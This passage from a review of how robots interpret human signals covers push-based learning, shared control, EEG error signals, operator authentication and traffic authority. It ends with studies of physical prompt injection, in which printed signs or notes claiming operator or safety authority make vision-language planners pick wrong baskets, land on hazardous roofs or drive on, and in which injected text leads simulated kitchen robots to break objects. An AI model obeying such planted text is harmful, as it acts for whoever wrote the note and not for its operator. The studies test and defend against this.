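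The recognition results are less convincing. *Towards Intuitive Human-Robot Interaction through Embodied Gesture-Driven Control with Woven Tactile Skins* reports accuracy of nearly 100%, but the data consisted of 140,000 artificial variations, 1,000 per original recording, which implies only about 140 recordings. If variations of the same recording appeared in both the training and the test data, the test was easier than recognizing a new person's gestures. The study does not report a rate of false triggers. Measuring it would require recording people as they lean on the arm, brush past it or wipe it clean.

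### Learning from a push

Most robots designed for physical contact treat a push as a disturbance. Under impedance control, the usual method, the arm behaves like a spring. It yields while someone pushes and returns to its planned path when they let go. This is safe, but if the plan is wrong, the person has to keep pushing until the task ends.

Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, treated the push as evidence about what the person wants. Their robot scores possible paths by features such as the cup's height above the table, each with a weight, and follows the path with the best score. When somebody pushes the arm, the robot bends its planned path in the direction of the push and treats the result as the path the person had in mind. It then adjusts the weights:

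θ_new = θ_old + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

Here θ is the set of weights, ξ_R is the robot's planned path and ξ_H is the path after the person bends it. Φ adds up each feature along a path, and α sets how much one push shifts the weights. Suppose the planned path has a total height of 50 and a downward push lowers that total to 30. With α at 0.01, the weight on height falls by 0.2. Height now counts against a path, so the robot replans and keeps the cup lower after the person lets go.

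Ten people with technical backgrounds tried this with an arm that carried a cup along a 15-second path. In each of three tasks, the robot started with a wrong objective, and the participants had to make it keep the cup upright, carry it closer to the table or steer it away from a laptop. They used less force and spent less time pushing when the robot learned than when it used impedance control alone. On a seven-point scale, they rated the learning robot's understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, compared with 1.70 for impedance control.

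Participants did not find the learning robot more predictable than the ordinary one. They rated the learning robot 4.70 and the ordinary robot 4.90 for how easy it was to anticipate its response, not a significant difference. One participant said that after a hard enough push the robot seemed to "fall into another mode". That person got the result they wanted without understanding what their push had changed.

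Bajcsy and colleagues told participants what the robot should do and asked them to correct it, so the pushes in the study were intentional. The robot also knew the relevant features beforehand. The results therefore support learning from intentional corrections, but do not show how the robot would respond to an accidental bump. The update rule has no term for accidents, so a bump that bends the path downwards teaches the robot to carry cups lower.

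Deliberate pushes can also teach a robot the wrong thing. Someone who presses a cup towards the table may tilt it as well, and the robot may then learn to tilt cups. Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (*Physical Interaction as Communication*, 2021) call this unintended learning. They had the robot find the one feature that a push changed most and adjust only that feature's weight. Twelve people compared this with a robot that adjusted every weight after every push.

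Updating one weight at a time led to fewer changes in the wrong direction, and gave a better final objective when both the cup's angle and its height needed correcting. When only the height was wrong, the robot ended up with a better angle but a worse height than when it updated all the weights at once. The method helps the robot decide which part of a push to learn from, but still assumes that the person meant some part of it as a correction.

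### Detecting a push that fits no hypothesis

A robot can misread a physical correction if it has no feature for what the person is correcting. In one of Bobu and colleagues' examples, the robot has a feature for the cup's distance from the table but not for its angle. A person twists the cup upright, which also moves it slightly up or down. The ordinary learning rule treats the change in height as the intended correction, and the robot begins to oscillate as it responds to height changes the person didn't intend.

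Bobu and colleagues look at how efficiently the person pushed. The robot works out the gentlest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows about, and compares it with the actual push. If the person used far more effort than this, they were probably trying to change something else. Instead of fixing β in advance, the robot estimates it for each push:

β = k / [2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²)]

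Here u is the actual push, u* is the gentlest equivalent push, and ‖u‖² measures effort. k is the number of joint torques in a push, seven for this arm, and λ sets how strongly the robot assumes people avoid effort. If λ is 1, the person's push has an effort of 10 and the gentlest equivalent has an effort of 9, then β is 3.5, and the robot has a plausible explanation for the push. If the gentlest equivalent has an effort of only 1, β is about 0.39. Values of β mean little on their own, so Bobu and colleagues calibrated them on corrections from another 12 people, some aimed at features the robot knew and some at features it didn't.

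The robot then scales how much it learns from the push by the probability that it can explain it. If that probability is low, the robot hardly changes its objective. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification instead, while one that receives only occasional corrections could discard the push and carry on. Even if the robot learns nothing from the push, its arm should still yield, because a push it can't explain may come from someone whose hand is trapped.

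In the user study, 12 people corrected the robot in four tasks. In two tasks, the correction involved a feature the robot knew, and the new method performed about as well as the usual one. In the other two, the robot didn't have the relevant feature, and its path stayed closer to the ideal with the new method than with a fixed β. Participants also reported less unintended learning. They did not report that the robot understood them or completed the task any better. This makes sense because a robot that ignores a correction to the cup's angle still has the cup at the wrong angle.

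The method can fail when an unknown goal resembles a known one. Bobu and colleagues asked people to guide the arm so that the cup stayed away from their body, but the robot had no feature for distance from the body. Some of the paths also kept the cup away from a laptop, which the robot did have a feature for, so it became confident that people were protecting the laptop. A longer list of hypotheses doesn't necessarily help, because it increases the chance that one of them will fit by accident. Separating the explanations requires more varied input than a single push provides.

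After registering a push, the robot learns nothing from further forces until it has finished planning a new path. If someone pushes the arm, sees that the robot has misinterpreted the push and immediately pushes back, the second push may have no lasting effect.

### Shared control

In shared control, the user steers throughout and the robot helps. A person moving a robot arm with a joystick may struggle to line up the gripper with a cup, so the robot guesses which object they are aiming for and corrects the path. Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy-Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, describe this as prediction followed by blending. In its simplest form:

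motion = (1 − w) × user's command + w × robot's command

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and can rise with the robot's confidence. At 0 the user has full control, and at 1 the joystick has no effect.

If the robot guesses the wrong goal, it can move the arm against the user's command. Suppose the user steers past the cup at 10 centimetres a second to reach a bowl just beyond it. The robot has no record of the bowl, gives the cup a 73% probability of being the goal, sets w to 0.73 and commands the arm back towards the cup at the same speed. The arm then moves backwards at 4.6 centimetres a second while the user pushes the joystick forwards. Limiting w to less than 0.5 would keep the arm moving forwards whenever the two opposing commands have equal speed, but the robot would help less when its guess is right.

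*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) describes a robot that considers every goal on its list, weighted by probability, instead of committing to a single guess. It then chooses the movement with the lowest expected cost. If the cup and the plate stand on the same shelf, raising the arm helps with either, so the robot can assist before it knows which one the user wants. In the user study, people finished tasks faster and with less input than with prediction and blending, but they disagreed about which method they preferred because some wanted more control. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani et al., 2017) also applies the approach to people and robots working as a team.

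To make the calculation manageable, this approach assumes that the robot will learn the true goal at the next step. Bajcsy and colleagues use the same shortcut and point out that the robot therefore never acts to gather information. It has no reason to pause or ask which object the user wants, because it plans as if the uncertainty is about to disappear.

Shared control has one advantage over a single inferred command. The user's hand stays on the joystick, so the robot keeps receiving new evidence and the user can keep resisting. But if the user wants something outside the robot's list of possible goals, that evidence only shifts probability among wrong answers. Losey and colleagues also note that this line of work treats the goal's position as the only unknown. A user who wants the robot to approach the right cup more slowly can't express that through the goals.

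### Brain signals that follow an error

A person's brain responds to mistakes, including other people's, with a characteristic electrical signal called an error-related potential. Electrodes on the scalp can usually detect it within half a second. It may be the purest case of an implicit command, because it occurs without training and sometimes without the person being aware of the mistake.

Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals*, used a person's EEG signals to correct a Baxter robot choosing between two objects. A light showed the person which object was right, and the robot moved its arm sideways to indicate its choice. A computer then analysed 800 milliseconds of the person's brain activity. If it detected an error signal, the robot switched to the other object before reaching forward. Twelve people took part. Seven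 only watched while the researchers recorded their responses, and five took part with the system connected to the robot. The researchers excluded one of those five, who had been meditating.

In a later analysis of the connected sessions, the classifier was right 64.17% of the time, against 56.49% by chance. It performed worse live, when it had fewer examples to learn from. The researchers had programmed the robot to choose correctly in 70% of those trials, so it would have picked the right object more often without the brain signals than by following the classifier.

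The reason is that correct choices outnumbered mistakes. If the classifier were right 64% of the time after both correct choices and mistakes, then in 100 trials it would detect about 19 of the 30 mistakes but raise about 25 false alarms over the 70 correct choices. More than half of the robot's corrections would then be new errors. The proportion of false alarms rises as robots make fewer mistakes, so a signal of this quality is most useful with a robot that is often wrong.

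When the robot misread the first brain response and visibly did the wrong thing, people produced a second error signal that looked more promising. It was about twice as strong on average. In the later analysis, the classifier identified it with 73.99% accuracy overall, and 86.51% when the robot had started correctly and then switched by mistake. A robot could use this signal to reverse its own correction, but Salazar-Gomez and colleagues had not yet tried that live.

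The setting was unusually favourable because there were only two options and a switch under the arm signalled to the computer exactly when the first movement began. No switch could do this for the second movement, so the researchers estimated its start from the average delay measured in earlier trials. A robot working in a kitchen gives its user many things to react to, and an error signal would not identify which of them was wrong. The system also needs 800 milliseconds of recording, during which an arm moving at half a metre a second travels 40 centimetres.

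### When people don't know they have given a command

The argument for implicit channels is that people produce these signals anyway. Nobody has to learn a vocabulary or find a button, and a person whose hands are full can still look at something or notice a mistake. Bajcsy and colleagues' study supports the claim that implicit channels reduce effort, since participants pushed less when the robot learned. The time saved with the tactile skin is weaker evidence for implicit channels, because its gestures are explicit commands that users had to learn. That result instead supports putting the controls on the robot's arm.

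However, people who don't know that a signal counts as a command cannot withhold it, and they can hardly suppress a brain response they are unaware of. They may also not realise that they caused the robot's next action, and so may not know how to reverse it. The participant who thought the robot had entered another mode was at least trying to change its behaviour. Someone who leans on the arm while reaching for a towel would have even less idea why the robot responded.

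A robot can show the goal it has inferred before acting on it. The Baxter robot did this by moving its arm sideways first, which gave the person something to react to. A robot that learns from being pushed could say "keeping cups lower". Bobu and colleagues say that conveying what the robot has learned remains to be done. A display requires the person to be watching, and a robot that announces every small inference requires some of the effort it was meant to save.

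Designers can also keep the assistance reversible. The tactile skin stops the arm when the person lifts their fingers, and a joystick user can steer back if the robot's pull is weak enough. The robot could reset weights learned from a push to their old values at the end of the task unless the person chooses to keep them, so that one accidental bump doesn't affect every cup it carries afterwards. But reversing a command only helps if the robot can undo the action, as it can after moving a cup to the left but not after pouring it out.

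For actions that can't be undone, the simplest policy is not to let inferred commands start them. A robot could slow down, hold an object lower or move closer in response to a glance or a push, but require an explicit command before it cuts, pours or lets go. Whether it should then also ask for confirmation depends on how likely a mistake is and how much harm it could do. The robot may not be able to tell by itself which actions need an explicit command. Bobu and colleagues mention a robot with no concept of fragility, which cannot tell why someone wants it to handle a glass gently. It would also have no reason to treat dropping the glass as worse than dropping a sponge, so somebody has to decide in advance which actions an inferred command may never start.

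## How a robot can tell who is giving the signal

A robot that requires an explicit command before a dangerous action still has to tell who gave it. Anyone the camera can see can make a hand sign, and a visitor's thumbs-up looks the same as an operator's. The robot therefore has to check the person's face, clothes, position or way of moving, or use a second channel such as radio.

### Signed radio commands

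A radio command can carry proof of its origin. In a simple version, the controller and the robot share a secret key K. With each command, the controller sends a counter that goes up by one every time, and a short tag:

tag = F(K, command, counter)

Nobody can practically work out the output of the function F without the key. The robot calculates the tag itself and ignores the message if its result differs from the tag that came with the message. Changing "lower" to "raise" would require a different tag, and the counter lets the robot reject an old message that arrives a second time. A digital signature does the same job with one key for signing and another for checking, so the robot doesn't have to store the signing key.

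Some robots and industrial remote controls have used links that don't check who sent a command. The usual remedy is to sign the messages, but Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models* that encryption and signature checks can delay the link between an operator and a remote robot. A delay matters more to a surgeon steering an instrument continuously than to someone who sends a single "start" command.

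A signature identifies the device, so if an operator leaves the controller on a bench, whoever picks it up can send correctly signed commands. Signing also doesn't guarantee that a message will arrive. Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh (2026), in *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control*, flew a small drone in a university building with many wireless access points. Commands timed out in flight, including an emergency stop.

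Gestures could have the same protection if the person wore a ring or glove that sensed each gesture and digitally signed it before sending it by radio. But a bystander who needs to warn the robot won't be wearing one.

### Attention, identity and authority

Suppose a man in a warehouse beckons to a robot forklift. The robot has three separate things to find out about him.

| Question | What the robot can observe | How it can be misled |
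|---|---|---|
| Is he addressing this robot? | His distance, the way he faces, where he looks | He is beckoning to a colleague behind the robot |
| Who is he? | His face, gait and style of movement | Poor light makes his face look like someone else's |
| May he give this command? | A uniform, a vest, the post where he stands, or his name on a staff list | He is a visitor who has borrowed a vest |

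A robot doesn't always need all three answers. Drivers obey a traffic officer without knowing the officer's name. A surgical robot may need to know who is at the controls, because everyone in the room wears similar clothes. A robot that recognises someone must also know what that person is allowed to do. The forklift might recognise a trainee and still have to refuse a signal to drive, if trainees may stop it but not drive it.

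### Checking the operator's face

Salih and colleagues wrote control software for a commercial drone. The software accepts gestures only when it recognises the operator's face. They compare six gesture systems for drones, and only theirs and one from 2024 check who is signalling. The camera first takes 20 pictures of the operator's face. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and the software averages the lists into a template. During a flight, the software compares each new face with the template and calculates a similarity score, where 1 is a perfect match.

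The software starts accepting gestures when a score reaches 0.55, and stops only after three scores in a row fall below 0.45. Suppose five successive pictures score 0.60, 0.50, 0.40, 0.42 and 0.50. The software accepts gestures throughout, because only two scores in a row are below 0.45. With a single cut-off at 0.55, it would accept gestures only in the first picture.

Salih and colleagues measured how often the software rejected the real operator.

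| Test | Score required | Operator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Stored pictures | 0.18 | 0.32% |
| In flight | 0.18 | 7.3% |
| In flight, each frame judged alone | 0.55 | 35.1% |
| In flight, with the two-level rule | 0.55 to start, 0.45 to continue | 19.3% |

On the stored pictures, a cutoff score of 0.18 made false acceptances and false rejections equally common. That test used only 76 pictures of the operator, so the 0.32% is less precise than it looks, because a single rejection would have counted for 1.3%. The rise in flight is still large. Video compression, blur, changing light and the way the software crops faces are all likely causes, but the tests did not separate their effects.

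Raising the required score to 0.55 then added more rejections than switching to flight video had. Salih and colleagues chose the higher threshold because a stranger who is accepted gains control of the drone, while an operator who is rejected only has to repeat a gesture. That reasoning works for "go left" but less well for "stop". Rejections probably come in runs, since an operator who turns away stays turned away for a while, so rejecting 19.3% of frames doesn't mean rejecting one gesture in five.

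The two-level rule made the drone less erratic, cutting mode switches from 78.5 a minute under a plain cut-off to 15.7. But in 20 trials with an impostor, it accepted the wrong person in 5.6% of frames, while the plain cut-off never did. Presumably the software had accepted the operator and had not yet detected the change of person.

Distance limited the software more. In a test on the ground, it accepted the operator in 80% to 95% of frames between 0.5 and 1.5 metres, in 37% at 1.75 metres, and in almost none at 2 metres or more. Standing that close to an 87-gram drone is reasonable, but standing that close to a large machine could put the operator in more danger than a bystander's gesture, which the check was meant to block.

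The software checks that the operator's face and a hand are in view, but not that the hand belongs to the operator, so the drone may obey a bystander who gestures beside the operator. Better face recognition would not fix this. *GESSURE* (Jha, Ishita and colleagues, 2022) describes a desktop-computer program with a similar weakness. It turns on gesture control once it recognises the user, even if other people are in the picture, so it also confirms that the user is present but not that the user gave the command.

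A robot could try to trace the arm from the hand to the shoulder and face. Salih and colleagues consider linking the hand to the person the most valuable extension of their work. The robot would need a clear view of the arm, but people often stand partly behind equipment or each other.

The drone's face check is meant to keep bystanders from taking control by accident. It doesn't test whether a face belongs to a live person, and the paper doesn't present it as a security measure.

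The check also raises a privacy concern. Salih and colleagues keep the operator's template only in temporary memory for the session, so no lasting store of faces can be leaked. But the software still looks for every face in view, including those of people who never agreed to it. Jha and colleagues' program saves the user's pictures in a folder, and its training data included the faces of four other people as examples of strangers.

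### Recognising an operator by how they move

A face check at the start of a session can't show who has the controls ten minutes later. Yan and colleagues tested whether a remotely operated robot could keep checking who its operator is by recognising how that person moves.

Ten people aged 18 to 28 wore a virtual-reality headset and used a handle with force feedback to move a ring from peg to peg, a simplified version of a standard exercise for surgeons. Each person practised 10 to 15 times and then completed the task five times. The computer recorded the ring's velocity, its orientation, and the applied force 60 times a second.

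Yan and colleagues described the movements with hidden Markov models. Such a model treats a movement as a series of stages that the computer cannot observe directly. Each stage makes some measurements more likely than others, and each has a certain probability of leading to the next. Every participant had three models, for carrying the ring, inserting it and pulling it out. With each new measurement, the computer updates a score for every stage:

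ψⱼ(t) = maxᵢ [ψᵢ(t−1) + log aᵢⱼ] + log bⱼ(oₜ)

- *ψⱼ(t)* is the log-likelihood of the best explanation that ends in stage *j* at time *t*.
- *aᵢⱼ* is the probability of passing from stage *i* to stage *j*.
- *bⱼ(oₜ)* measures how well stage *j* fits the new measurement *oₜ*.

The computer then picks the person whose models give the last few seconds of movement the highest likelihood. If the natural log-likelihood is −120 under Ana's models and −125 under Ben's, the movement is about 148 (e⁵) times as likely under Ana's.

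To simulate a change of operator, Yan and colleagues joined the first half of one person's attempt to the second half of another's. They measured how long the second person's score took to overtake the first's.

| Movement examined | Correct person identified | Average time to detect the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 70.12% | 0.49 seconds |
| 3 seconds | 79.63% | 1.51 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 79.78% | 2.35 seconds |

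Guessing among ten people would be right about 10% of the time, so people's movements contain information about who they are. Using five seconds of movement instead of three added almost no accuracy and made detection slower. The method did better on recordings of people using a da Vinci surgical robot. With one second of movement, it was right 92.78% of the time for seven people suturing and 81.13% for five people tying knots. It was right 91.75% of the time for needle passing, but that test had only two people, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

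These methods aren't accurate enough to lock a robot's controls automatically. With an error rate of 30%, the computer would attribute about three minutes of an operator's ten minutes of work to someone else. The robot would be unusable if it stopped at every mismatch, but waiting for a long run of mismatches would give an impostor more time at the controls.

Accuracy also varied widely between people. With one second of movement, the computer recognised one participant 93.89% of the time and another only 47.13%. Ten participants are too few to show who tends to be harder to recognise, or how often the method would fail among a hospital's staff. Yan and colleagues also picked the model settings that did best on these recordings, which probably makes the reported accuracy a little too high.

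The swap test was easier than real life in one way, because the computer already had models of both people. It would have no model of a stranger, so if it simply picked the best match, it would identify the stranger as whichever operator they most resembled. A usable system would need to reject anyone whose best score fell below a minimum, and it would need to be tested on people it had never recorded. Yan and colleagues argue that their test was harder than real life in another way, because both people were doing the same harmless task and an attacker's movements would probably differ more.

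The study recorded each participant on a single day, although tiredness, stress and growing skill can change how someone moves. It suggests updating the models after each verified session. That might help, but it also means keeping recordings of employees at work, and a manager could use them to see when someone was tired, as well as who was operating the robot.

### Who may direct traffic

Road traffic is a hard case because drivers regularly have to obey people they have never met. Under section 21462 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver must obey traffic lights "unless otherwise directed by a police or traffic officer", so a red light doesn't justify ignoring an officer who is waving cars through.

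California also makes it an offence to disobey peace officers (section 2800), people whom a local authority has appointed to regulate traffic (section 21100.3), and school crossing guards (section 2815). A 2007 edition of the California Code includes firefighters (section 2801). Each provision depends partly on what the person is wearing.

| Person giving the direction | What they must wear | What they must be doing |
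|---|---|---|
| Peace officer | Uniform | Performing duties under the code |
| Local traffic appointee | Official insignia | Carrying out their appointed duties |
| Firefighter | Badge or insignia | Protecting personnel in the course of duty |
| School crossing guard | Official insignia | Protecting someone who is crossing near a school |

An automated car can use a camera to detect a uniform and may be able to tell that a guard is helping a child across the road, but it can't check whether the local authority appointed the person. Human drivers can't either, and mostly trust the uniform and the scene. Recognising clothing is therefore a reasonable start, although the car would accept a convincing costume.

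The authority of flaggers at roadworks is less clear. None of these four provisions names them, and drivers usually rely on the vest, hand-held sign and cones. A passer-by who waves cars around a crash has even fewer visible signs of authority. *Chapter 10.08* of at least one California town's code prohibits unauthorised direction of traffic, so a passer-by who does this there may be breaking the law.

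California now holds manufacturers responsible when there is no driver to cite. The Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* reports that from 1 July 2026, police can issue a "notice of AV noncompliance" when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. Manufacturers have 72 hours to respond, according to Inside Global Tech, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict or suspend their permits. Manufacturers must also provide a two-way link for emergency crews, answer it within 30 seconds, and direct their cars to leave an area within two minutes when local emergency officials order it electronically.

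None of these measures lets a car determine whether the person in front of it is an officer. The electronic order comes closest to making this unnecessary, because a digital message can carry proof of who sent it. But the order clears a whole area, and an officer who needs one car to reverse out of an ambulance's way may have only seconds to move it.

Developers have claimed for years that their cars can follow officers' directions, and Salon's *Waymo driverless cars now understand hand signals from police officers* (2019) reported one such claim. Waymo (2024) lists "real-time response to first responder hand signals" among its cars' abilities, and reports that the testing company TÜV SÜD confirmed on a closed course that the cars recognise officers' instructions. Waymo has said more about this ability than about how its cars decide who counts as an officer. A test with real officers shows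 whether the car follows them, but testers would also have to put people without authority in the road to find out whether it would follow anyone else. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, an article about the company's November 2026 recall over manually directed intersections, Hogan asks what happens if the person waving a car through a red light isn't a police officer.

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, review how automated vehicles deal with human authority. One recogniser they discuss identified traffic controllers' gestures almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, but under controlled conditions with a limited set of signs. They propose that the car separately estimate its confidence in what the gesture means and its confidence that the signaller is legitimate. If the car is 97% sure that a gesture means "go" and 60% sure that the person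 is an officer, and the two judgments are independent, it should be only about 58% sure that it has a valid order to go. Software that passes on only the 97% figure would badly overstate the case for driving through a red light.

The car also has to work out whether the officer is addressing it. An officer in the middle of a junction may hold up a palm to one lane while waving another forward, and both signals are valid. If a car in the stopped lane follows the wave, it drives into cross traffic even though it recognised the officer and both gestures correctly.

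### Strict and loose identification

A strict check protects against impostors but makes the robot ignore more people it should obey. Suppose people wave a fleet of cars through red lights 1,000 times, and officers give 990 of those signals. A loose check rejects 3% of officers and accepts 5% of impostors, so the cars ignore about 30 officers and obey an impostor about once in every 2,000 signals. A strict check rejects 20% of officers and accepts 1% of impostors, so the cars ignore 198 officers and obey an impostor about once in every 10,000 signals.

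These numbers are invented, but the pattern will hold wherever most signallers are genuine. The strict check turns away 168 more officers for every 0.4 impostors it stops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Driving through a red light on an impostor's signal could kill someone. Ignoring an officer may only cause a delay, but a car that stays put until it is certain can also do harm. Tandon and colleagues list a robotaxi that stopped near a fatal shooting in Austin in 2026 and obstructed an emergency medical vehicle. They also cite testimony at a 2024 California legislative hearing that an automated car drove away from police officers during a stop.

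Part of the conflict disappears if the robot treats a stranger's signal as information about the scene. Suppose a woman in ordinary clothes runs towards a car at a green light, waving both arms because a child has fallen in the road ahead. She has no authority to direct traffic, but section 21462 also lets drivers depart from the lights when necessary to avoid a collision or in another emergency, so the car doesn't need her authority to stop. Her waving is a good reason to think there may be a hazard, and the car can slow down and check the road ahead without knowing who she is.

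This works for warnings because slowing down is usually safe even if the woman is wrong. It doesn't work for a stranger who waves the car through a red light, since an empty-looking junction is weak evidence that crossing is safe. The car would need to see a uniform or ask a remote assistant. The assistant can often judge a scene better than the car, but sees the uniform through the same cameras and can't check whether the person has been appointed to direct traffic. As with recognising the gesture itself, the car should require less proof for "stop" than for a command that overrides a safety rule.

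Strict checks may also burden some operators more than others. If a robot recognises one operator 94% of the time and another 47%, as happened with Yan and colleagues' participants, the second person will have to repeat many more commands. Salih and colleagues tested their face check on a single operator, so their results cannot show whether it works equally well for people with different skin tones, ages or face coverings. A company that deploys such a check should measure rejections for each operator, because an acceptable average could still include someone whose commands the robot ignores half the time.

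## When robots read signs as instructions

A robot cannot check the face, uniform or movements of the person who wrote a printed sign. If it reads ordinary writing, and not only special markers like the ones divers carried, it may act on any label, poster or note in view without knowing who wrote it or who it was meant for.

### How text in view reaches the planner

Many newer robots plan with a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text and answers in text. For example, if an operator asks a robot arm to put a fruit in the blue basket, the software sends the model this request and a camera picture. The model returns a plan with the item to pick up, the basket to use and a list of steps, and other software turns the steps into movement.

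Inside the model, one component converts the picture into lists of numbers, and another does the same for the words of the request. Both sets of numbers share a common format, so a language model can process them together. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, write this as a formula, given here with simpler letters:

y = L(V(I), T(p))

*I* is the image and *p* is the written prompt, which contains the operator's request. *V* and *T* convert them into numbers, *L* is the language model and *y* is its answer. If there is a note on the table, *V* passes on information about its wording, and *L* can use that wording in the plan. Nothing in the formula marks the request as an order and the note as part of the scene. Training may teach a model to tend to favour the request, but the software doesn't enforce this.

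*Physical prompt injection* is possible because a robot's model can mistake a note for an order, and it requires no access to the robot's software. Better vision would not prevent it, because it can happen even when the camera works perfectly and the model reads every word correctly. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, calls the underlying problem one of "semantic authority". A robot has to know both what a text means and what that text is allowed to change. A poster meant for people can have the same effect, even if its writer had no malicious intent.

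### Drones, cars and a robotic vehicle

Burbano and colleagues tested whether signs could change the decisions of two models, GPT-4o and the smaller InternVL2.5. They used software to search for effective signs, then tried the signs on pictures not used in the search. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL2.5, no sign | InternVL2.5, with sign |
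|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a roof for a drone's emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Find a particular car from the air | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Decide how a car should drive | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

InternVL2.5 often gave the attacker's answer even when no sign was present, so the signs account for only part of its errors. In the driving task, they raised its error rate by about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made almost no such errors without a sign, but it was much easier to mislead with one than InternVL2.5 was, perhaps because it reads text better.

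The drone result also held up in a flight simulator. With no sign, the drone always landed on a clear roof instead of a neighbouring one strewn with debris. When the debris-strewn roof had a sign, the drone went there in 92% of runs.

For the physical test, Burbano and colleagues parked one robotic vehicle in front of another, so that the correct decision was to stop. They printed their signs and photographed the scene with the rear vehicle's camera in varying light. Without a sign, GPT-4o chose to drive on in 4.3% of cases. This rose to 87.8% with a sign on the front vehicle and 92.5% with one beside it. For InternVL2.5, the rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1%. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned a possible collision but cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

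These rates are for an attacker who knows the instructions the software gives the model and can test signs in advance. Cruder attempts can fail. In two of the examples, someone held up a simple sign and the driving model still stopped for pedestrians. Both models are several generations old, and newer ones may respond differently.

### Paper notes on a sorting table

*Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026), a study from Singapore, used ordinary printed notes and no automated search. The researchers photographed a robot's workspace from above, with toy fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. Three models had to plan how to put a fruit in the blue basket. The researchers tested 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, using three layouts of the table and three wordings of the operator's command. They repeated each combination ten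 times, for a total of 5,670 trials across the three models. The study scored only the plans, and no robot arm moved.

The misleading notes succeeded in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The harmless greeting never changed the basket. The repeats used the same picture and command with the model's randomness set to its minimum, so each percentage is based on 180 different situations rather than 1,800.

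The kind of note mattered more than the layout. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, while those attributed to an operator, a control system or a safety authority worked in 57% to 80% of trials with GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on the command. The models could not check these attributions, and apparently the attribution alone was often enough.

GPT-4o and Gemini were most vulnerable when the operator gave the most detailed command, which spelled out the whole sorting rule. Attacks then succeeded in 31.8% of trials with GPT-4o and 41.2% with Gemini. Notes that proposed a different rule worked in 20% and 38% of trials under this command, but had no effect under the two shorter ones. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that when a command states a rule, a note has something to replace.

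The researchers also asked each model to explain its plan. The explanation mentioned the note in 99.9% of the successful attacks, and they conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. That may be too strong, because the requested format put the explanation after the choice of basket, so it could be a later justification. The explanations do show that the models had read the note.

Samarakoon and colleagues attribute Qwen's low rate of compliance to paying less attention to text, and write that it complied whenever it mentioned a note. But by their own figures, Qwen's explanation mentioned and rejected the note in 20.2% of the failed attacks, or about 345 trials, compared with 90 trials in which it complied. Qwen therefore rejected the note in about four in five of the trials where it mentioned one. The same calculation gives roughly two in five for Gemini and one in four for GPT-4o.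 These counts are approximate because the researchers sorted the explanations by keyword, but Qwen may be better at rejecting notes than the researchers suggest.

### One planner for several robots

A single model can also plan for a whole team of robots, so text seen by one may affect the others. Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi tested this in *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), using a simulated kitchen with GPT-4o-mini as the planner. The robots had a household task, such as putting food in the fridge, and the inserted text was meant to make them break two objects or carry out a dangerous four-step sequence.

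The simulated robots could not read, so the researchers added the text directly to the list of things a robot had observed. They call their rates an upper bound because a real camera would sometimes misread a sign. The bound accounts only for reading errors, so another model or more persuasive text could still produce higher rates.

One robot completed 20% of the destructive actions when a plain order appeared among its observations. It completed 50% when the same order appeared in the task description, so the model treated the two sources somewhat differently. That difference mostly disappeared with more persuasive wording, and two of the texts led the robot to complete 70% through the observations alone. The four-step sequence was harder to trigger, and the robot completed an average of 15% of its steps across three wordings, compared with 63% of the simpler goal.

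In a team of two, the planner received both robots' observations in one request. When the text appeared only in the first robot's observations, the second robot took part in the destruction in all five runs. When the text appeared only in the second robot's observations, the first robot never took part. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute this difference to the model having chosen the first robot's action before it reached the text. This is doubtful, because a model reads the whole request before it starts to answer. The order of the observations may well matter, but five runs per condition can't establish why.

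The researchers then used a separate request to plan for each robot. The text spread to the second robot in three of five new runs with the shared request, but never with separate requests. The first robot still followed the text it had seen, so the robots completed 50% of the destructive actions instead of 90%. The separation was incomplete because the robots still shared a memory. One specially written message entered that memory in all five runs and appeared in the second robot's stated reasoning in four, but the robot acted on it in only one.

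In 13 of the 30 team runs that tested this spread, the robots finished their household task and also broke everything they had been told to break. An operator who checked only whether the food was in the fridge would have missed the damage.

### Three defences and what their percentages mean

Samarakoon and colleagues tried three defences on the sorting task.

**Defensive prompting** adds a warning to the model's written instructions that the scene may contain text and that the model should follow only the operator's request. This is the easiest defence to add because it needs no new software, but it works only if the model follows the warning rather than the text in the scene.

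**Two-stage verification** uses the same model to check the proposed plan in a new conversation. The model receives the picture, the operator's command and the plan, then judges whether the plan follows the command. If not, it supplies a corrected plan. The new conversation leaves out the reasoning behind the first answer, but every plan takes two requests.

**Text masking** uses text-recognition software to find any writing in an image and cover it with a plain colour before the image reaches the model. This works however readily the model follows written instructions, provided the software finds the text.

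The table shows how often the misleading notes still succeeded.

| Model | No defence | Defensive prompting | Two-stage verification | Text masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 0% |
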